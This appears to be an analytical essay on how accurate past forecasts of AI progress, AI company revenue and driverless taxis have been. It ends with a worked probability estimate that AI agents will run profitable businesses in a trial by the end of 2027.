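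Across all 38 questions in the tournament, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The experts were more accurate on AI, but this may be partly because they were more optimistic about technology in general. They were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about carbon capture, which made them less accurate on that question. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

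Two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend formula. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such formulas. Even so, the result weakens the case for replacing a measured trend with a panel's opinion.

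The wording of questions still affected forecasts after months of discussion. The median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI existed. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AI could cheaply replace all human labor by 2070. The second question probably used a stricter definition, but it allowed twenty more years.

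### Benchmark scores a year ahead

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to grade, because they have a number and a date. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2022. According to Planned Obsolescence, the superforecasters expected about 13% on MATH and considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. Steinhardt's own forecast had been even lower than theirs.

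A year later, he made new forecasts for mid-2023. They were quite accurate, with the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his predicted range and the MMLU result at the 66th. Superforecasters in the tournament later that year still underestimated AI progress.

For 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people. Epoch AI, which reviewed the results, described the typical participant as a junior AI professional. Half of the participants expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, was 1.1, and the best actual score was 1.13. The table shows the other four benchmarks together with Steinhardt's two. The last column divides the actual improvement by the forecast improvement, both measured in log-odds, so a figure above 1 means AI improved faster than expected.

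| Benchmark | Score at the start | Forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 7% | 13% | 50% | 3.8 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 44% | 57% | 68% | 1.9 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (using a computer), 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), 2025 | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), 2025 | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |

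On Cybench, the forecasters expected the score to rise from 35% to 62%, a gain of 1.11 in log-odds. It rose to 82%, a gain of 2.14. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected about twice the improvement that occurred, although their forecast was only 7 percentage points too high.

Epoch AI thinks many people underestimated Cybench scores because they judged the tasks hard instead of extending the trend, and thought companies would avoid publicising a model's hacking skills. On SWE-bench Verified, some people reasoned that companies were training for the test and that scores would soon approach the maximum. Epoch AI finds this reasoning sound and can't fully explain why scores stopped short of the maximum.

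The same people did worse at predicting events than scores. They gave median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' risk of 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for weapons such as biological ones, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score is (0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²)/3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few for a firm conclusion, and a rating is also a company's decision. But the 2027 question also has a yes-or-no answer that depends partly on what organisations choose to do.

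### Intervals that are too narrow

Overconfidence can be visible before anyone knows the outcome. In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, each given as a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of human competitors the best AI system would beat in a programming contest.

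Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found that readers' ranges on this question were so narrow and so far apart that no single result could fall inside more than half of them. Any reader could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving a range of "0% to 100%". Carlini saw the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought language models were useless.

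If errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the truth half the time has to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. For example, a forecaster who is "90% sure" that something will happen in two to four years might need a range from about half a year to five and a half years. Carlini's readers chose to take part, so they may be more overconfident than professional forecasters. The researchers of 2016 did much better, as only one of their ranges had turned out to be wrong by mid-2023.

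### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

Todd scored forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026, including his own, which he made as part of the expert panel that also considered the Millennium problems. In August 2025 he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The best model reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, for the end of 2026. The best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

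Months before Todd made his forecast, AI Digest's participants predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. Todd and the panel both had newer information, but they predicted a lower score for a year later. The benchmark was the same, so the difference must come from the forecasters.

Recent forecasts of AI time horizons were out of date almost immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's predictions of the longest tasks AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best published figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the public 3. Todd says AI reached three hours that month. His own forecast of six hours still looked about right in October.

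The panel's longer-range answers suggest that superforecasters have changed their minds. In the 2022 tournament they were more cautious than the experts, but on this panel their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

AI 2027 erred in the other direction. In this scenario, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. According to Todd, events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, although many readers thought it absurdly fast. If that pace continued, an event the scenario places in December 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029.

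The estimate of 70% to 90% is the forecasters' own, and they had to choose which developments to compare. Their scenario also described the path they considered most likely, while their median expectation was slower. Keeping pace with the scenario is also easier in its first 18 months than in the later part, where AI speeds up its own development.

### How one number spoiled the biological anchors model

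It is easier to tell why a forecast was wrong when it came from a model rather than a survey, because a model has separate inputs to check, while a survey collects opinions. The most influential model of AI timelines was *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, written in 2020 by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Its median date for transformative AI was about 2052.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. She based this on several comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs and the total performed by all animal brains during evolution. She then estimated how fast the computation available for training would grow as spending rose, chips got cheaper and algorithms became more efficient. She combined the two estimates to predict when a developer could afford the training.

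*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the model's odd biological comparisons held up fairly well, as did its forecasts of spending and chip prices. The main error was Cotra's assumption that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, the model predicted that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

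Such an error compounds. After six years, effective computation was about (10.7/3.6)^6, or nearly 700, times what the model implied. If the gap between the systems of 2020 and the target was a factor of a trillion, the time needed to close it is

ln(10^12)/ln(growth per year)

which gives 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold growth. Astral Codex Ten reports a similar change in Davidson's later version of the model, whose median moved from 2043 to 2030 with the corrected numbers.

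Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms improve came mainly from one study of image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it is a broader goal. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the best tricks. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this input. By 2022 she had moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040.

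Nobody can yet grade the date she forecast, because people still disagree about whether and when AI will meet her definition. The model's main fault was overconfidence, as it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Using a range of values for algorithmic progress instead of a single figure would have shown how heavily the result depended on that assumption.

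### Why recent forecasts were too slow

In the benchmark table, the typical gain was about 1.6 times the forecast gain. That is a large error, though much smaller than the 28 years on the Millennium problem would suggest. The six results range from half the forecast gain to almost four times the forecast gain, so 1.6 is only a rough guide.

Many forecasters did not trust the latest trend. Todd writes that AI progress sped up in 2024 and that he was unsure whether the faster pace would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old rate and the new one. That was sensible given how little data there was, but his forecasts were too low because the faster pace continued.

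Forecasters also underestimated how fast the inputs to AI would grow, as Cotra did with algorithms. In the 2022 tournament, both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost around $100 million to $180 million. Anthropic's $8.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 makes those estimates look far too low.

A simpler cause is out-of-date information. The 2022 researchers predicted a poker result that had been achieved three years earlier, and the 2026 panel predicted a time horizon that a new model was about to reach. It helps to check whether a published forecast has already come true before using it.

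### Are the surprises selected for attention?

A list of famous misses makes forecasters look worse than they are, because writers remember very bad forecasts, such as those for the MATH benchmark, and rarely mention a median that was off by one percentage point. Grading every question in a set fixed in advance protects against this. In AI Digest's set of five benchmarks, two results were close to the forecast, two were above it and one was below. The tournament's four published AI results all point towards underestimation. Underestimation is still the more common error in these sets, but it is less dramatic than the famous misses suggest.

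The timing of grading also distorts the record. Until AI reaches a milestone, only forecasts that were too early can be proved wrong. If AI hasn't reached a milestone by the end of 2026, a prediction of 2025 has already failed, but a prediction of 2054 would be proved wrong only once AI reached the milestone ahead of that date. This helps explain why the early record looks so optimistic. Simon and the forecasters behind the 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data predicted things that had not happened, and nobody could have shown that a forecast of human-level AI was too late.

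Predictions of a score on a fixed date avoid this problem because they can be too high or too low. The benchmark forecasts are therefore the best evidence available, although they cover only skills that somebody thought worth measuring.

### Should new forecasts be shifted?

Alexander argues against casually moving forecasters' next prediction earlier, even if their past predictions of AI progress were too slow. He writes that good forecasters already think about their own biases, so an outsider who adjusts their numbers is replacing hundreds of considered guesses with one quick guess. People also tend to see bias only in those who disagree with them.

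The 2016 survey supports him. Moving all of its dates later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.26, and moving them earlier by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29.

The benchmark table allows a second test. Someone who had concluded from the 2021 contest that AI improves at least twice as fast as people expect might have doubled every predicted gain for 2025.

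| Benchmark | Original forecast | Forecast with doubled gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 83% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 87% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 58% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 96% | 80.9% |

The correction would have almost eliminated the error on Cybench but made the other three forecasts worse, raising the average error from about 10 percentage points to 12. The main reason is that the correction suited the superforecasters of 2021, who expected slow progress. AI Digest's participants already expected fast progress, so it overcorrected their forecasts.

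Alexander's argument is weaker for broad panels, whose members have kept underestimating AI after several years of surprises. Moving a panel's forecast modestly earlier is reasonable if the same kind of forecaster made the past errors on the same kind of question. Dividing the predicted wait by 1.5 would be close to correcting for the typical error in the benchmark table. If a panel in December 2026 expected agents to be able to run a small business well in three years, this correction would move the date from the end of 2029 to the end of 2028. That is still a year too late for the 2027 question, so the width of the panel's range would matter more than the correction.

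## Are forecasts that AI will earn money less accurate than forecasts of what it can do?

Forecasts of what AI companies will earn have been too low by about as much as forecasts of benchmark scores. Forecasts of when machines will do a whole job without human help have often been too early, especially those made by company leaders. The 2027 question involves both kinds of forecast, because it is about money and requires agents to work alone.

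### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) commissioned 111 questions about AI progress for a tournament on Metaculus. They covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) used these to test whether forecasters had expected too much or too little.

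A forecast of a quantity spreads probability over many possible values. Prieto checked where the actual value fell in that spread. If the forecasters had given a 70% chance to lower values, the result was at the 70th percentile. Over many unbiased forecasts, results should land at every percentile equally often. If they cluster at high percentiles, progress was faster than the forecasters expected.

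The 69 results together showed no bias. When Prieto separated them by subject, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated hardware and the number of papers. They had also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain an error that small.

This seems to suggest that people underestimate AI's abilities and overestimate its effects on the world. Prieto had doubts about that reading because most of the answers came in before or soon after ChatGPT's release. In a later comment on the article, he added that the biggest hardware errors came from a temporary jump in the price of graphics chips, and that the other subjects had fewer questions than the benchmarks.

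Prieto's article doesn't break the 69 questions down by subject, but the economic result would be weak evidence even if we generously assume that 15 of them were economic. The percentiles of unbiased forecasts have a standard deviation of about 29 points, so the average of 15 has a standard error of 29/√15, or about 7.5 points. Luck alone could put that average anywhere from about the 35th to the 65th percentile, so the test could easily miss a considerable bias. The results are even less informative because technology companies' share prices tend to rise and fall together. Share prices also depend on interest rates and on profits that investors expect decades from now, so they are a poor measure of what AI earns.

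The forecasts were not very accurate on any subject. On average, they gave the actual value about 1.6 times the probability it would have had if every value in the range were equally likely, compared with about 4.5 times for all such questions on Metaculus. Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus objected that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual on the site and makes them harder to predict.

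Optimists were also overconfident. When a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, results would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

### Revenue forecasts

AI companies often report annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In a fast-growing company, this is far more than its revenue over the past year. In December 2024 Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, took part in AI Digest's survey. She later recalled in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she had forecast combined annualised revenue of $17 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in December 2025. The actual figure was almost twice as high, although $17 billion was close to what the three companies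 took in over the whole of 2025.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast of all the survey's participants was $16 billion. The table adds the forecasts Todd collected and his own.

| Forecast | What it covers | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest participants | Three companies, December 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Cotra | Three companies, December 2025 | $17 billion | $30.4 billion |
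| AI 2027 | Largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Cotra | Three companies, December 2026 | $110 billion | Not yet known |
| Todd | Leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Not yet known |

All four forecasts with a known outcome were too low. Even the AI 2027 scenario predicted that the largest company would earn little more than half of what Anthropic was earning by September 2026.

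AI Digest's participants made two errors of about equal size. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, 1.36 times as much. The participants also expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold during 2025, but it grew about 4.8-fold, 1.4 times as much. Together, these errors made their forecast too low by a factor of 1.9 (1.36 × 1.4).

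On a logarithmic scale, used because revenue has no upper limit, revenue rose 1.5 times as much as the participants forecast. Scores rose 1.4 times as much as they forecast on OSWorld and 1.9 times as much on Cybench, so they were no worse at forecasting revenue than at forecasting some of the benchmarks. They overestimated at least one change outside the laboratory. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did.

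Cotra's forecast for December 2026 will probably be too low as well, since two of her three companies had reached a combined revenue of $100 billion by July. But she gave a wide range, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion may be too high. For OpenAI and Anthropic to reach it by themselves, their revenue would have to grow by about 18% a month from July to December, roughly as fast as it grew earlier in the year.

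### Why sellers can prosper while agent-run businesses lose money

An AI company gets paid whether or not its customer makes a profit. Andon Market lost money, but its computing bill was revenue for its suppliers. If a thousand such shops each spent $1,000 a month on a model, the seller would take in $12 million a year, even if 900 of them were going bankrupt.

Most buyers also use AI in a way that makes it easier to profit. Suppose an agent charges $10 for a piece of code that would have taken a programmer 45 minutes to write, and the programmer needs 15 minutes to check it. If the programmer's time costs $80 an hour, the company saves $60 on writing, spends $20 on checking and $10 on the agent, and gains $30. The company already has a product and customers. An agent founding a business has to find both before its work is worth anything, and nobody checks its work for mistakes.

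Rising AI revenue is reasonable evidence that supervised use pays, because companies are unlikely to spend years renewing something that loses them money. It is weak evidence about autonomous businesses, and some of the revenue comes from companies still experimenting, which don't yet know whether the expense is worthwhile.

### Agents at work and one-person companies

In January 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Coding agents did become a common tool in 2025, so on a generous reading the first prediction came true. The second is more doubtful. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% that most forecasters on his panel had expected. They were too cautious again, but assisting with 5.7% of tasks is far from transforming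 companies. Most forecasters had also expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd says they were right.

Altman's claim is almost impossible to grade because he said "might." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more precise. In May 2025 an interviewer asked him when a company with a single human employee would be worth a billion dollars, and he answered 2026, with 70% to 80% confidence. No undisputed example had appeared by early December 2026. Polsia, with possibly $10 million in revenue, would reach a billion-dollar valuation only if investors paid 100 times its revenue. They might in a boom, and Amodei's forecast would then come true without the company having made any profit. It also would not show that AI can run a business alone, since the one employee could make all the decisions.

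Todd's rule of thumb is that when the head of an AI company predicts something within six months, it takes six to eighteen months. By that rule, if a chief executive expects agents to run profitable businesses in a year, it would take one to three years. The rule is based on an unusually fast 18 months for AI, and mostly on claims about what models can do. In an older industry that also promised to replace human workers, the delays were much longer.

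### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are a useful comparison because they work and millions of people have paid to ride in them, but they still don't seem to be profitable.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions that executives had made about self-driving cars by 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that eighteen had reached their deadlines by the end of 2025, and none had come true. Brooks chose the list himself and applies a strict standard, which excludes cars that can call a remote human for help. But some promises about self-driving cars failed by any standard. In early 2019 the head of Tesla promised a million robotaxis on the road by 2020, and years later Brooks put the actual number at zero.

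Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was the most successful of these companies and still fell far short of its early plans. In March 2018, Jaguar Land Rover announced that it would build up to 20,000 cars for Waymo in two years, enough for a potential million trips a day (*Jaguar I-PACE will be the first premium self-driving electric vehicle*). Waymo had about 1,500 of them on the road in May 2025, when it stopped taking deliveries. In October 2026 it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*. That is about 71,000 a day, or 7% of the potential million.

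Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in February and hopes to reach a million a week by the end of 2026. If it meets that target and weekly rides keep growing by the same number each month, Waymo will need about eight more years to reach a million rides a day.

Waymo's recent promises have held up better. At the start of 2026, it planned to expand from five American cities to ten, and by October it served fifteen. But when it raised $16 billion in February, it said the money would help it enter more than twenty additional cities that year.

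Pessimists made mistakes too. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless service would pick up and drop off passengers anywhere they liked in a major American city before 2032. By his own account, Waymo had something that looked and felt like this in San Francisco eight years before that date. He doesn't count the prediction as failed because humans still help the cars, so its grade depends on whether a service with human help counts as driverless.

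#### The losses

Waymo's accounts are not public, but Alphabet reports results for a group of small businesses that includes it. In the third quarter of 2026, this group had revenue of $372 million, up 8% from a year earlier, and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up 43% (Hong, *Fortune*, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). If Waymo accounted for only half of the loss, it lost an average of about $160 per ride. Much of that would be the cost of developing the technology and entering new cities, so an extra ride in San Francisco doesn't necessarily lose money.

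Some of the costs come from operating without a driver. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found from the state regulator's data that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Waymo also employs people to answer passengers' calls and others to advise the cars remotely. It pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. Brooks argues that how often humans have to intervene will determine whether the business is profitable.

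An online shop should become profitable much sooner after the technology works than a driverless taxi service, which needs expensive cars, depots and permits. But the agents in Andon Labs' latest real-money trial already had the same problem as the taxis, making sales but no profit.

### A record across all subjects

The annual State of AI Report, led by the investor Nathan Benaich, grades its own predictions a year after making them. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 failed. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partly right prediction counts as half.

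These figures offer little support for the idea that business is harder to predict than research. Among predictions made up to 2024, the success rate was 75% for the ten about products, adoption and company behavior, 63% for the sixteen about research, and only 38% for the four about investment. These samples are tiny, and the report's own team grades the predictions and has to decide what counts as partly right.

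A success rate is also difficult to interpret without probabilities. An excellent forecaster who predicts only unlikely events could be right 48% of the time, while someone with no skill could do better by predicting near-certain events, such as the sun rising. Because the report gives no probabilities, nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

Many of the failed predictions described developments that did happen, but later than predicted. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. Nobody did in that time, though the industry passed that mark soon after. The team also underestimated some trends, for example by predicting that investment in humanoid robots would fade. An error of a few months would matter just as much for the 2027 question, since the answer would still be "no" if an excellent trial were published in February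 2028.

### What stands between capability and profit

#### Rare failures that cost a lot

An agent can do almost everything right and still lose money. Suppose an agent runs a shop that earns $5 on a normal order, but one order in 500 costs the shop $3,000, perhaps because the agent sells a dangerous product. Spread over all orders, these failures cost $6 per order, so the shop loses about $1 per order even though 99.8% of its orders go well.

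A short trial would probably not reveal this. If each shop handles 200 orders in six months, a given shop has a 0.998^200, or 67%, chance of having no such failure and reporting a profit of $1,000. With ten independent shops, the chance that six or more report a profit is about 79%, although the ten together lose money on average. The 2027 question depends on the number of profitable businesses, regardless of the size of the losses, so this kind of agent would usually pass.

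One accident helped end Cruise, the General Motors company that was first to offer a regular driverless taxi service in downtown San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a person whom another vehicle had just hit, and the company was not fully open about it. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.

#### Supervision

People usually guard against rare failures by having someone ready to step in, but this is expensive, and there may not be enough staff when many agents need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so cars waited at junctions and blocked traffic.

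A company that employs enough people for an ordinary day will have too few on such a day, and employing enough for the worst day is expensive. Agents running online shops could cause a similar problem if a payment company changed its rules overnight and they all asked their owners what to do. Waymo responded by letting its cars decide more for themselves during power cuts, which reduces the cost of supervision but removes a safeguard. Progress also isn't always steady. Brooks reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

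#### Regulation, liability and trust

Getting permission to operate can take longer than developing the technology. Tesla's chief executive wanted to expand its taxi service to six more cities by the end of 2025. Brooks reports that the company was in none of them when the year ended and apparently could not get permits, even with a human on board to intervene.

An online shop needs few permits, but its owner is still responsible for what the agent does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The sum was less than 1,000 Canadian dollars, but a similar loss could close a business with only $1,000 in the bank.

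New businesses also have to earn strangers' trust, whether a person or an AI runs them. An agent can write a good product page in minutes, but it still has to wait for honest reviews and returning customers. This may partly explain the low sales in Andon Labs' trial, where visitors who clicked on an ad found a shop that had opened that week.

#### Slow organisations

The best-known argument that such obstacles determine how quickly people adopt AI is in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor. The paper counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small. It argues that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and one of its examples is a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but much worse in hospitals.

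Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan went further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI could transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress. If AI discovers drugs faster, for example, patients will still have to wait years for clinical trials. They think such delays could be shortened, and want to find out how institutions could test drugs faster.

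They also believe that agents are improving much faster at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading agents. This claim is about ability rather than organisations, and it may matter more for the 2027 question. Deciding what to sell is an open-ended task, so some of what looks like slow adoption may be due to agents not being good enough yet.

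### Can a software business avoid these obstacles?

A new online business avoids many of these obstacles. It has no employees to retrain, no old procedures to replace and no managers to convince. If it sells templates or reports, a typical mistake leads to a refund rather than a death. Agents in Andon Labs' trial were selling to strangers within days, whereas a taxi service needs years of preparation in each city. The argument about slow organisations is therefore much stronger for hospitals and large companies than for the ten small businesses in the 2027 question. That question's conditions can be met without any change in the wider economy.

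The reply has limits, because an online business still depends on companies that process payments, sell advertising and host websites, and any of them can close an account that looks suspicious. An online business that sells to other companies also has to wait for them to approve the purchase.

Low barriers also attract rivals who rent the same agent and compete the profit away, so profits are hardest to keep in the markets an agent can enter most easily. Businesses protected from this usually have something slow or expensive to acquire, such as a licence, a reputation or a fleet of cars. In a six-month trial, though, an agent may only need to stay ahead of its imitators until the trial ends.

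## What probability do the methods give for the end of 2027?

The worked estimate below gives about a 10% chance that AI agents will be reliably profitable by the end of 2027. Someone who expects slow commercial adoption could defend 1%, and someone who trusts current trends 31%. The inputs are illustrative judgements, so readers can replace any they disagree with and redo the multiplication.

### From a base rate to three factors

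A reasonable starting point is the base rate of about 7% that Davidson's formula gives after four failed years, with a first-trial probability of one in ten. That is the chance that agents become reliably profitable within a year. It takes no account of how much agents have improved, or of whether anyone will run and publish the trial that the question requires. Splitting the question into three factors makes room for both:

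P(yes) = P(trial) × P(customers | trial) × P(profit | trial and customers)

The vertical bar means "given". P(trial) is the chance that someone runs a qualifying trial and publishes it by 31 December 2027. The customers factor is the chance that agents in such a trial find paying customers for most of the businesses and keep operating for six months, with no human making the decisions. The profit factor is the chance that most of the businesses then take in more than they cost, including computing.

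Each later factor has to be conditional on the earlier ones. Suppose a forecaster gives agents a 50% chance of finding customers and a 25% chance of making a profit. No business makes a profit without customers, so the 25% already includes the difficulty of finding them. Multiplying the two gives 12.5%, which counts that difficulty twice. The forecaster should instead multiply the 50% by the chance that agents with customers make a profit, which is also 50% here. The trial factor affects the others too. A published trial is some evidence that the agents perform well, because a laboratory is more likely to finish and publish a six-month trial if the first weeks go well.

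Splitting a question into many factors and multiplying them tends to give too low a probability. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. Trump's win doesn't by itself show that the forecast was bad, since 2% events sometimes happen. But the same method would have given all 17 major candidates a combined chance of only 27%, although one of them was almost certain to be the nominee. A candidate who has survived four stages is strong, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be well above 50%.

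The same would happen here if someone added separate factors for finding a sponsor, opening bank accounts, getting advertisements approved and so on. Five steps at 80% each give 33%, and ten give 11%, even though 80% sounds generous for each step. People are also reluctant to write 98% for a step that is nearly certain. And a long list of steps describes only one route to success, but an agent that can't advertise might still sell through a marketplace.

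### Three sets of inputs

A trial of ten businesses would need $10,000 in capital if each started with $1,000, as in MMM-Bench. Computing would add about $240,000 over six months if each business spent $4,000 a month on it, as agents did in earlier trials.

A forecaster who trusts slow commercial adoption might give the trial 25%, because researchers tend to stop when agents do badly. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs explains that the agent had not impressed the researchers enough for them to run it longer than 24 hours. The same forecaster might also give customers 35%. In the later trial with seven models, almost every agent chose to sleep for most of its 72 hours, and one slept for more than 40 in a row, according to Bottleneck Labs. The agent behind Running Unattended found another AI selling similar products that still had no revenue after about 200 days, longer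 than the six months in the 2027 question. At the Stockholm café, the agent sometimes ordered bread too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu, Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

The same forecaster gives profit a 12% chance, since driverless taxis still seem to lose money, as do many human founders in their first six months. The median superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did not expect AI to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation until 2047, even assuming that it happens this century. This offers some support for the low figure, but selling energy reports to builders is a far easier task.

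Someone who trusts current trends would give the trial a 65% chance of happening. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), Andon Labs opened its Pion platform to outsiders because it wants experiments in far more kinds of business than it could run itself. It has already committed $270,000 in rent to its San Francisco shop over a three-year lease, which is more than a ten-business trial would cost. It would probably also publish a bad result. Observer reported Petersson as saying that failures are fine because they show how far away full automation is.

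The trend forecaster gives an 80% chance of agents getting customers by the end of 2027, because agents have already sold to strangers within three days of opening. It gives a 60% chance of profit, because computing is getting cheaper quickly and a profit of one dollar counts, so an agent that is slightly ahead can stop spending.

A forecaster between these two might choose 45% for a qualifying trial, 60% for customers and 30% for profit. Andon Labs often repeats its tests with new models, but a qualifying trial has to last six months and count computing costs, and MMM-Bench did neither. On customers, Cotra's forecasts for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence said that by the end of the year AI could probably organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, but probably not a wedding for 100. A small online business is somewhere between the two. Profit gets only 30%, partly because a trial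 may include several models. If it had the same 15 businesses and three models as MMM-Bench, at least eight businesses would have to be profitable, so one excellent model running five of them would not be enough.

| Factor | Slow adoption | Between | Current trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run and published in time | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Customers for six months, given a trial | 35% | 60% | 80% |
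| Profit after all costs, given both | 12% | 30% | 60% |
| Probability of a "yes" | 1% | 8% | 31% |

The 7% base rate is about the agents rather than the trial, so it should be compared with the product of the customers and profit factors alone, which is 4%, 18% and 48% for the three forecasters. The middle forecaster therefore claims that progress since 2023 raises the chance of success to about two and a half times the base rate, which is calculated from the count of failures alone.

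A reader who can't choose between the three should average the products, which gives 13%. Averaging the inputs before multiplying gives 9%, which is too low because the inputs tend to be high together. If agents are good at finding customers, they are probably also better at making a profit, and laboratories have more reason to test them.

### Checking the inputs against the trends

The trend in Remote Labor Index scores reaches 80% in June 2027 using Claude Fable 5.2's score and in February 2028 using Claude Opus 5.5's. A trial has to start by about April 2027, when the two trend lines are at 72% and 40%. Its agents would therefore start with scores below 80%, on work that clients had already defined for them. This makes the 80% estimate for customers look a little high.

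However, a trial can change models partway through. Andon Labs did this at both its shop and its café, and the 2027 question doesn't rule it out. An agent that does poorly in May could get a much better model in August, with two or three months left to recover its losses.

Revenue per dollar spent is a more direct check on the profit factor. In MMM-Bench, Fable's five businesses each took in about $140 and spent about $342. With computing included, at a rough estimate of $430 each, they took in 18 cents for each dollar of cost.

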